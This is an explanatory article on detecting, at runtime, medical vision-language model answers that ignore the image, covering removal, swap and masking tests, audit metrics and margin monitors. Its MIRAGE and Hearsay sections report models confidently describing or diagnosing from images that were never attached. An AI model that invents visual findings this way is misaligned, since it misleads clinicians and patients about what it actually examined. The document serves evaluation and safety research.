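# Runtime detection of visual grounding failures in medical vision-language models

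## How a medical model can answer without using the image

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can answer questions about an image in text. In medicine, the image may be a chest radiograph, a CT slice or a photograph of a mole, and the answer may be anything from a single "yes" to a full report. Some of these models are general commercial systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Others, such as Google's MedGemma, had extra training on medical images and text. Any of them can produce a fluent answer without using the image, which researchers call a failure of visual grounding. This failure is hard to catch because the answer may well be correct. Runtime detection software runs alongside the model in daily use and accepts or flags each answer as the model produces it.

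### From a scan and a question to a probability

The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma is a good example because its design is public. It receives the scan as an image of 896 × 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the next steps for Gemma 3, the model on which MedGemma is built. The image encoder divides the image into 4,096 squares of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16. A linear projection then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the length that the language model uses for words, which is 2,560 numbers according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). These 256 vectors are the image tokens.

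The question takes fewer steps to process than the image. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, called text tokens, and looks up a vector for each. The image and text tokens then form one sequence. For short radiology questions, the prompt in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) puts the image first, then a request for a very short answer, then the question.

The sequence passes through 34 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, with weights computed afresh for each input. After the last layer, the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities: p(token) = exp(z of that token) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. For a yes-or-no question, p(yes) and p(no) are available at this point. For a longer answer, the model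 picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

This calculation does not guarantee that the image tokens affect the answer. Their attention weights may be tiny, or they may raise the logits for "yes" and "no" by the same amount. The output, nominally p(answer | question, image), can then be indistinguishable from p(answer | question).

Training can give a VLM little reason to use the image. Developers train the model to put high probability on the reference answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) show that, under this objective, the best possible model that ignores every image falls short of the best possible model by H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V). This is the average uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, minus the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. If 81% of the answers in a set of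 yes-or-no questions are "yes", the uncertainty without the image is at most 0.70 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. For a finding present 95% of the time, it is at most 0.29 bits, so the penalty for ignoring the image is small. More data of the same kind does not raise the penalty. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training sets contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects a model for answering in those cases. Their proof concerns the ideal minimum of the training objective, so it explains why a model can fail this way, but how often a given model does so has to be measured.

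### Where the words settle the answer

A model can sometimes answer from the name of the finding alone. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested several versions of MedGemma on 861 yes-or-no questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs. One version had been further trained to give consistent answers when questions were reworded. In 95.7% of cases involving vertebral degenerative changes, this version's answer stayed the same under every rewording and when the radiograph was removed. The figure was 80.4% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and zero for infiltrates. Common findings were the worst affected, as one would expect if the model had learned how often the answer for each finding is "yes".

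A model that favors one answer can score well without using the image if that answer is usually correct. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems, including a text-only MedGemma model. On 452 questions in which the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, a multimodal system that had the radiographs. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers, the same text-only model scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

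Clinical text is a stronger cue, and a more legitimate one, since a radiologist also wants to know why the patient came in. It becomes a problem when a model relies on it instead of the scan. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 chest radiographs as normal or abnormal, with text from the patient's record alongside. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached an accuracy of 0.83 with image and text, and the same with text alone. Swapping in a radiograph from a patient with the opposite diagnosis lowered accuracy against the original label only to 0.82, while swapping in such a patient's text lowered it to 0.18 and 0.17. Random guessing would have given 0.50, so the models were following the misleading text.

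The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. If the wrong options are implausible for the body part, a model can eliminate them without the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) drew the wrong options for disease questions from diseases of the same region and added "no pathology seen" to each list. Text-only accuracy on their multiple-choice questions fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) started from a pool of brain MRI questions on which text-only accuracy exceeded 80%. They dropped question templates with one dominant answer, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, spread the correct options evenly over the four positions and deleted dataset names from the wording. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6%, where chance was 39.5%, which shows that most of the apparent ability had come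 from how the questions were constructed.

### Correct, confident and grounded

An answer is correct if it matches the truth about the patient, confident if the model assigns it most of the probability, and grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image. The model would give an ungrounded answer whatever the image showed. An answer can have any one of these three properties without the others.

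Sadanandan and Behzadan give a case from the same fine-tuned MedGemma. The question was whether a chest radiograph showed any acute abnormality. With the radiograph, the model put p(yes) at 0.07 and answered "no", which was correct. With the radiograph removed, p(yes) was 0.18 and the answer was still "no". A clinician would have received a right answer, held with 93% confidence, that the model was going to give anyway. The image did shift the probability a little, so it was not wholly inert, but the decision did not hang on it. (Removing the image is a rough test of groundedness; swapping in another patient's image is a stricter one.)

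The same model was asked about infiltrates on another radiograph, where the correct answer was "yes". Without the image, p(yes) was 0.79. With the image, it dropped to 0.07 and the model answered "no", which was confident and dependent on the image, but wrong. The model also wrongly answered "no" to a question about a feeding tube, but that answer was hesitant and ungrounded, with p(yes) at 0.38 with the image and 0.41 without it.

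On PadChest, 463 of this model's answers stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed, a combination that Sadanandan and Behzadan label "Dangerous". Of these, 99.6% were correct. Another 23 answers stayed the same under rewording but changed when the image was removed, and 26.1% of those were correct. Part of this gap is built into the test, so it is not proof that images do harm. On a yes-or-no question, an answer that changes when the image is removed is the opposite of the text-only answer. It must therefore be wrong whenever the text-only answer is right, which is common in data where 81% of the answers are "yes". The results still show that a high score on such questions is no evidence that the model used the scan.

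A model's confidence is also a poor proxy for whether it used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. The models had been no more confident in the correct answers that then changed than in those that stayed the same.

### MIRAGE and later tests

The best-known measurement of how often models answer without an image comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, Stanford, March 2026). The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without attaching an image or hinting that one was missing. They tested late-2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants). GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60%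 of the time. Adding a stock instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5 returned a formatted report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size.

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images, using the same prompts. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was near the top of that range for the medical ones.

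That ratio can mislead because it doesn't account for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consisted of yes-or-no questions in this paper, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Results elsewhere in the paper also vary more than the headline figure suggests. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 specialist questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 877 (44%) correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 (38%) correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a ratio of 49%. Images therefore added slightly more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy than the text alone had supplied, which does not fit the paper's claim that this never happened. Even so, 38% is nearly double the 20% expected from guessing.

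Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark called ReXVQA, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every large multimodal model they compared and outperformed the radiologists by more than ten percent on average. This seriously undermines the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about clinics, where questions do not come from the same template as the training set. The experiments show that a model can answer without a scan but, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, not that it ignores a scan when it has one.

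Later models differ widely. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 with a prompt that mentioned one attachment and gave the patient's age, sex and race, but nothing was attached. Each model had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis field empty. GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of patient description and image type, Claude did so for 6, and Gemini rarely did. Claude's refusals depended on the wording of the prompt. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole" on a 65-year-old white man, but refused every time when "skin mole" was changed to "skin lesion".

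In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions drawn from ten domains. Pooling the models raises this figure, and any single model would score lower. Having the image improved accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. Neither study repeats the 70–80% measurement, so that figure should be cited only for the models of late 2025, although later models clearly show the same behaviour.

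### What a runtime monitor has to work with

A runtime monitor receives the image, the question and the answer, plus the token probabilities or the model's internal activations if the supplier exposes them. It does not have the correct answer, and it must run the model again to get the model's answer for a different scan.

An audit works under easier conditions than a runtime monitor. Lotfinia and colleagues had reference answers for 2,548 questions and could swap or black out the radiographs. They found that one model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, which would be enough for a hospital to reject it. Four other systems did use the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the radiograph was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label. An audit can measure that proportion, but it cannot show a clinician which answers in daily use were given without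 relying on the image. A monitor is meant to identify those answers.

A monitor can detect some of these failures. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes one that looks for blank or unrelated images. In one example, a model received an unrelated picture with a question about opacities near the right kidney, and answered that they were probably calcifications. The monitor withheld this answer and released a refusal instead. This kind of check can't detect when a model ignores a scan of the right patient and body part.

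A monitor's result also depends on which part of the output it reads. Vohra found that in 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma diagnoses, the accompanying text noted the missing image but the diagnosis field still contained a disease. A monitor reading only the text would have logged these cases as refusals, even though software reading only the field would have passed on a cancer diagnosis.

### Measuring a monitor

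Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and a later audit establishes that 300 of them were ungrounded. These invented counts show what a monitor did with them:

| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Accepted | 180 | 630 | 810 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of answers the monitor accepts, 810 of 1,000, or 81%. The miss rate is the share of ungrounded answers it accepts, 180 of 300, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of grounded answers it flags, 70 of 700, or 10%. Of the answers that reach the clinician, 22% are ungrounded, compared with 30% without the monitor.

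Most monitors compute a suspicion score and flag answers that exceed a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms and reduces coverage. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates ungrounded from grounded answers without fixing a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one ungrounded and one grounded answer, 210,000 in this example, in which the ungrounded answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the monitor tends to give grounded answers the higher scores. Sadanandan and Behzadan scored answers by how little the probabilities changed when the image was removed, and reached an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting their "Dangerous" cases.

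An AUROC means little without a definition of failure. The correct "no" about acute abnormality counts as a failure if the monitor is meant to catch ungrounded answers, but not if it is meant to catch errors, so a good result on errors does not show that a monitor detects ungrounded answers. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common failures are. If only 30 of the 1,000 answers were ungrounded and the monitor in the table kept the same miss and false alarm rates, 97 of its 109 flags would be false.

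## How researchers establish that an answer ignored the image

To compute a monitor's miss rate or AUROC, researchers need to know which answers were ungrounded. An answer to a single image does not show this, so they ask the same question with a different image and compare the two answers.

A changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one. With random sampling switched off, a model almost always gives the same answer to the same input. In Lotfinia and colleagues' question set, 88 combinations of radiograph and finding occurred more than once. Six of the eight systems gave matching answers on all 88, and the other two did so on 87 and 84. So if an answer changes when the image does, the image almost certainly caused the change, but if the answer stays the same, some other image might still have changed it.

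An answer that changes when the image changes may still not be grounded in the relevant anatomy. A model might answer "yes" to a question about pneumonia because the radiograph came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients, rather than because of anything in the lungs.

### Removing the image

The cheapest change is to leave the image out. Sadanandan and Behzadan write this test as a formula:

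image-reliant(x, q) = 1 if f(x, q) ≠ f(∅, q), and 0 otherwise

Here f(x, q) is the model's answer to question q about image x, and f(∅, q) is its answer without the image. The test takes one extra run per question and needs no reference answer or second patient. Because an image can shift a model's confidence without changing its answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the share of unchanged answers as an upper bound on how often the model relied on the text.

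That bound can be very loose. Suppose the text-only answer is always "yes" and the true answer is "yes" for 81% of the questions, as in their PadChest set. Now take a perfect reader, a model that examines every radiograph and is always right. It answers "yes" on 81% of the questions, which matches the text-only answer, so the test labels it "not image-reliant" on 81% of cases. The same argument works for any text-only answers. A perfect reader's answer equals the truth, so

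P(perfect reader labelled "not image-reliant") = P(f(∅, q) = truth) = accuracy of the text-only answers

The better the text-only guesses are, the worse a perfect reader looks.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma, without further training, on 861 PadChest questions with two possible answers each. Their published accuracies imply that 492 answers changed when they removed the radiograph, and that only 6 of those had been correct with it. Of the 369 unchanged answers, 358 were correct. Because each question had only two possible answers, the 486 wrong answers that changed must have become correct. MedGemma was therefore right on 486 + 358 = 844 questions, or 98%, without the radiographs, compared with 42% with them. A perfect reader would give the same answers as the text-only model on that 98% of questions, so the test would label those answers "not image-reliant".

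The removal test can make an accurate monitor appear to miss many failures. For example, a model might read 700 of 1,000 radiographs perfectly and answer "yes" to the other 300 without using them, where "yes" is the correct answer for 81% of each group. The test would label all 300 answers as ungrounded, along with the 567 correct "yes" answers that the model did read from the image. A monitor that flagged exactly the right 300 answers would then appear to miss 567 of 867 failures, a miss rate of 65%.

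The label also depends on what a model answers without an image, which varies even between closely related models. Without a radiograph, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma that Lotfinia and colleagues tested answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present, while MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "yes" to 8.1%. If both models read a radiograph properly and correctly answered "yes", the removal test would usually label the larger model's answer ungrounded and the smaller model's answer grounded. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions without an image, so the formula can't be applied to that model because there is no image-free answer to compare.

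If a model gives the same answer to a single question with and without the image, that proves only that it could have reached the answer without the image. If the answers differ, having an image affected the answer, but the effect need not come from anything clinically relevant.

### Blank images, noise and a cat

Replacing the image with an uninformative one keeps the prompt in its usual form. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with the same square of random noise and, in another run, with the same photograph of a cat. Three of their multimodal models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, answered "no" to the yes-or-no questions whenever they answered. They therefore kept their correct "no" answers, which made up 25.1% to 41.3% of their original correct answers, and lost every correct "yes".

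This test is useless for labelling single answers. It marks every correct "yes" as dependent on the image and every correct "no" as independent of it, regardless of how the model reached the answer. "No" is also a sensible reply when asked whether a cat has pneumonia, so the test cannot distinguish a model that looked for signs of pneumonia and found none from one that recognised the wrong kind of picture. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 cat questions, and on 1,562 of them it gave the reason that there was no chest.

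By contrast, LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of its correct answers, because it answers "yes" to everything, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1%. A classifier that uses only image features and cannot decline to answer said "yes" to 76.6% of the noise displays and 84.0% of the cat displays.

Removing the image and replacing it with a blank one can also lead to different conclusions about the same training. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested versions of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. The original scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with a plain gray image and 34.5% with no image. A version further trained on medical images and questions scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8%. The image's contribution therefore fell from 22 points to 4 after training when measured against no image, but stayed at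 about 13 points when measured against the gray image.

### Swapping in another patient's scan

A swap avoids both problems because the model still receives a real scan. What matters is which scan. If a radiograph shows an effusion and the replacement also shows one, a good reader should repeat its answer. If the replacement shows no effusion, a good reader should change it. Lotfinia and colleagues ran both swaps on every question about the presence of a finding and computed three quantities from the answers that had been correct on the original radiograph:

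- UAR (unrelated-image answer rate) is the share that stays the same after a swap with the same label.
- OFR (opposite-label flip rate) is the share that changes after a swap with the opposite label.
- SSP (swap specificity premium) is OFR − (1 − UAR), the extra changes that occur when the label changes too.

Three hypothetical models show how this fixes the removal test. The true answer is again "yes" for 81% of questions, and the text-only answer is always "yes".

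| | Unchanged when the image is removed | Changed by same-label swap | Changed by opposite-label swap | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The coin-tosser appears more dependent on the image than the perfect reader in the removal test, but it scores zero on the paired swaps. The 81% doesn't affect the swap columns because each question gets one replacement with the finding and one without it, so the replacements are balanced even if the original set wasn't. SSP is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement radiographs, so any model that gives the same answer to every image scores zero.

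Replacing the image with one that has the opposite label works properly as a test only when the model's original answer was correct. Suppose a radiograph shows an effusion and the model wrongly answers "no". The replacement has no effusion, so even a model that reads it perfectly will answer "no" again. This limitation matters because answers that are both ungrounded and wrong are the most likely to hurt someone.

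A changed answer after an opposite-label swap also doesn't prove that the model detected the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the label of one finding, so the two radiographs can also differ in view, other diseases, tubes and pacemakers. When they kept only the 680 questions whose replacements had the same view as the original, SSP ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 among the systems that use the image, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. This drop is consistent with some answers having depended on the view, but the smaller set's different mix of cases could also have contributed. The labels are imperfect too. An automated labeller extracted them from radiology reports, and its agreement with two radiologists was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

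### Eight systems under paired swaps

The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues is the most thorough application of these tests to chest radiographs. Its 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three sources. In the first, 452 questions asked about a finding that was always present and that radiologists had marked with a box. Another 1,400 covered 13 findings, with 50 present and 50 absent cases of each, plus 100 normal studies. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a deliberate error, described the radiograph. The swap results below come from the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.

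Five of the eight systems received the image and the question. Two language models received the question alone, as controls. The last system was the image-only classifier, a set of simple statistical models (one per finding) built on the frozen image encoder RAD-DINO.

Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their sorting rule before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if its SSP is above zero and the 95% interval excludes zero. It "ignores the image" if no correct answer changes under either swap. All other systems are "unstable".

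| System | Accuracy | Kept after same-label swap (UAR) | Changed after opposite-label swap (OFR) | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2%* | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
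| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |

*On the 1,852 finding questions, the only ones this classifier can answer.

Accuracy would have ranked these systems badly, because MedGemma-27B without any image beat two multimodal systems that had the radiographs. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, the systems that use the image had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 50%) of 57.4% to 66.0%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma.

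Results for Mistral-Small-4-119B show why the same-label swap is necessary. The model changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with a different label, which alone would suggest weak use of the image. But it also changed 13.6% when the new image had the same label, so almost none of its changes were due to the finding.

Results also differ widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The four systems that use the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation under the opposite-label swap, but three of them changed only 2.3% to 5.7% on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Evidence that a model uses the image overall is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to trust it on atelectasis.

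Lotfinia and colleagues also applied the same rule to 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and each system fell into the same category as before. This result was guaranteed for the two text-only controls, but not for the other six systems.

### Shuffling images without regard to the label

Many studies use a simpler swap, replacing the image with any other from the same benchmark. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it to examine reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model for each correct final answer. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained on about 23,000 text-only medical questions and another trained on medical images with questions. The test set had 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

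The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but it changed its answer on only 39.8% of shuffles, compared with 48.2% for the original model and 50.0% for the version trained on text alone. The models described visual details in 68% to 74% of their responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, they described visual details but gave the same answer after the shuffle.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the image-trained model ignored the image entirely in the other 60.2% of its answers, but this does not follow. If a share p of the true answers to a yes-or-no question is "yes", two randomly chosen images have different true answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, and 31% when p is 81%. A perfect reader would therefore keep at least half of its answers to such questions when the images were swapped. The drop in the share of changed answers from 48.2% to 39.8%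 is better evidence, since both models were asked the same questions, but it doesn't show that the lost changes were useful.

Results on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, suggest that a model has not always ignored the image when its answer stays the same after the image is swapped. The share of answers that changed fell from 43% in the original model to 29% in the image-trained one, while the gain in accuracy from using the correct image instead of a shuffled one grew from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues attribute this growth to better shortcuts in the text. But an answer that is the same with both images is either right with both or wrong with both, so it can't add to the gain. If there were 100 questions with two possible answers each, these figures would mean that the correct image helped the original model on 26 and hurt it on 17, and helped the trained model on 23 and hurt it on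 6. Most of the changes that disappeared would then be cases where the correct image had led the original model to a wrong answer.

In their most striking result, the text-trained model scored 65% on the pathology benchmark PathVQA with shuffled images and 56% with the right ones. But with 100 questions, that 9-point difference could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 21 points in favour of the shuffled images to 5 points in favour of the right ones.

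It is also unclear which manipulation produced the 39.8%. The follow-up paper by Zafar and colleagues, which used the gray images, reports the same shuffled accuracies and rates of change for these three models, but it describes the shuffle as scrambling patches within the original image.

An answer often counts as grounded when researchers remove the image but not when they shuffle it, or the reverse. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, ran a smaller Qwen model on 2,000 questions with the correct image, no image and a shuffled image. The model answered 1,034 questions correctly with the right image. Wang's percentages imply that 351 of these answers were correct only with the right image, and 339 stayed correct under both changes. The other 344, a third of the total, got conflicting labels: 230 stayed correct without an image but not with a shuffled one, and 114 stayed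 correct with a shuffled image but not without one.

The two comparisons also disagree about the effect of training. After Wang fine-tuned the model, the advantage of the correct image over no image rose from 15.3 to 16.6 points, while its advantage over a shuffled image fell from 20.5 to 18.3. The fall is uncertain because its interval just includes zero, but anyone who ran only one comparison would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they ran.

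### Near-identical images

Replacing an image with a very similar one is a harder test than replacing it with a random one, because the model has to detect a smaller difference. In their follow-up paper, Zafar and colleagues chose replacements with CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder that gives similar images similar vectors. Swapping an image for its nearest neighbour lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general benchmarks, such as questions about charts and everyday photographs.

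Several factors besides ignored images contribute to this large gap. The models' accuracy had less room to fall on medical questions. In the 400-question test, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 13 points higher with real images than with gray ones, so no swap could have lowered its score by anything like 48 points. CLIP was also trained mostly on ordinary web images, and such an encoder represents two chest radiographs as much more similar than two charts with different numbers. If the neighbouring scan shows the same disease, the model should keep its answer.

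When Zafar and colleagues built image pairs for training, they tried to exclude such cases by requiring the neighbour to have a different reference answer. But the two answers may belong to different questions. For example, an image stored with "yes" to a question about effusion and one stored with "no" to a question about fracture would count as a contrasting pair, even if both show an effusion. The highest similarity in each of the three training pools was 1.00, so some pairs may have been the same image attached to two questions.

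The researchers then trained a version called CORAL with an extra reward for changing its answer between the members of such a pair. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points, but the training made the model look worse on another test of image use. When the researchers shuffled the image, CORAL kept 69.8% of its answers, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

Another radiograph of the same patient is a more natural near-match. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) used such replacements for all but 19 of 3,199 chest radiographs and asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each. They ran each comparison with and without the original radiology report in the prompt. The answer changed in 20.94% of 44,786 trials without the report and in 4.26% with it.

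Whether the unchanged answers are failures depends on what the clinic wants from the model. They may be fine if it wants a summary of the report, but not if it wants a second look at the scan. In the version of the experiment without an explicit instruction to answer "yes" or "no", the few changes that occurred when the model had the report did not track the finding. Answers changed on 4.30% of trials where the label of the finding changed and on 4.81% of trials where it stayed the same.

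In the same experiment, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also recorded the margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), before and after each swap. With the report present, the margin moved by more than 0.5 on 32.2% of trials, although only 4.7% of answers changed. A shift of 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 1.65, so the yes-or-no answers missed many cases in which the image affected the output. However, when the finding's label did change, the margin moved towards the new label only 57.9% of the time with the report and 65.4% without it, where 50% would be chance. A change in the margin therefore shows that the image affected the output, but it is poor evidence that the model read the finding.

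### Masking the region a radiologist marked

None of the tests so far shows which part of the image an answer depended on. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues took the 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, and blacked out the boxed region. The correct answer in all these cases is "yes", so a model that relied on that region should switch to "no". Because any black rectangle might change the model's answer, they also blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

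Covering the finding with a rectangle changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, compared with 15.3% when the rectangle covered a matched control region. The figures were 29.8% and 9.6% for Gemma-4-26B, and 17.5% and 13.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models therefore depended more on the region containing the finding than on the control region, but the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B was only 4 percentage points, so most of its changed answers could have resulted from the rectangle itself.

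The image-only classifier is the most informative case. It receives no question text and had the highest SSP in the audit, yet covering the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. If an unchanged answer under the mask proved that the answer was ungrounded, the other 93.7% would all be ungrounded. It is much more likely that the rest of the radiograph contains plenty of evidence. An enlarged heart presses on nearby structures, fluid often collects on both sides, and sick patients have tubes. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had also drawn more than one box for the finding, and the mask covered only one.

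The boxes are not very reliable either. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 and judged that only 58 and 47 of them, respectively, covered the main location of the finding. Edema boxes were the worst, and each rater judged at most one of them accurate in each sample. This undermines one of the audit's more impressive results, that 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct edema answers changed under the mask.

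Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists read 100 positive cases with and without the masking boxes, a check that most such studies lack. The radiologists were told to use the rest of the image if a box covered what they needed. With the boxes in place, one changed 38.4% of his or her correct answers and the other changed 13.3%, while the three multimodal models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. The second radiologist kept about 87% of his or her correct answers without having ignored those scans, so an unchanged answer does not show that a model ignored the image. Even on the 50 cases whose boxes one of the radiologists considered accurate, the two changed only 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers.

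If masking the marked region changes an answer and the matched mask does not, that is fairly good evidence that the region mattered for that answer. If masking the region changes nothing, researchers learn very little.

The radiologists' scores showed that the images held information the models failed to extract. On a balanced set of 200 unmasked cases, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The comparison slightly favors the radiologists, who saw the images at 512 × 512 pixels while the models saw them at 224 × 224. The systems that use the image erred mainly through false alarms, answering "yes" on 40% to 49% of cases without the finding. On a separate set of 80 cases in which the finding was always present, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always answered "yes".

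### How far to trust the label on one answer

Evaluating a monitor requires classifying each answer as using or ignoring the image, and a single image swap is an unreliable way to do this. Gemma-4-26B changed about 54% of its correct answers when the radiograph was replaced with one that had the opposite label, and about 22% when the replacement had the same label. If changes unrelated to the label are equally common in both cases, around 40% of the changes after an opposite-label swap would have happened regardless of the new radiograph's label.

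A stricter rule would call a correct answer grounded only if it stays the same under the same-label swap and changes under the opposite-label one. The published figures imply that between 30.9% and 53.6% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers would pass. The lower bound assumes that every answer that changed under the same-label swap also changed under the opposite-label one. Some of the answers that fail will still be grounded, because a model that is wrong a third of the time will often use the replacement image but misread it.

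Testing more swaps per question would give stronger evidence that an answer ignored the image. If an answer stays the same on n randomly chosen opposite-label radiographs, then with 95% confidence, the share of such radiographs that would change it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one unchanged swap, which is almost no evidence, but falls to 26% after ten and under 10% after thirty. Lotfinia and colleagues used one replacement of each kind, which is enough to compare systems. Thirty per question would take tens of thousands of runs on a set the size of theirs, which is practical for an audit of an open model.

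When an answer stays the same however the image is changed, researchers can look for the words in the question that produced it. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with frames from gallbladder operations. It kept the image and the correct answer fixed but removed the name of the instrument or organ from the question, and indicated it with a box, an arrow or a description instead. The accuracy of five fine-tuned models fell by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar wording, because the models had trained only on the original questions. Still, rewording questions in this way can locate a cue that no image test can identify.

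The choice of label matters most for monitors that run the model a second time without the image. Such a monitor computes the removal label directly, so it would score perfectly against that label. But if the text-only answer were always "yes", the monitor would flag even a perfect reader on the 81% of PadChest questions where "yes" is correct. Testing such a monitor fairly requires labels from image swaps.

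## Monitors that read confidence and margins

The runtime monitors that need the least compute run the model only once, on the patient's own scan. They measure how much more confident the model was in its answer than in the alternatives, and flag the answer if the difference was small. Some read the token probabilities directly, while others use a confidence figure that the model includes in its reply.

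### The algorithm

For a yes-or-no question, a margin monitor works as follows:

1. Run the model on the scan and the question, up to the position where the answer begins.
2. Read the scores z(yes) and z(no) that the model gives to the two words.
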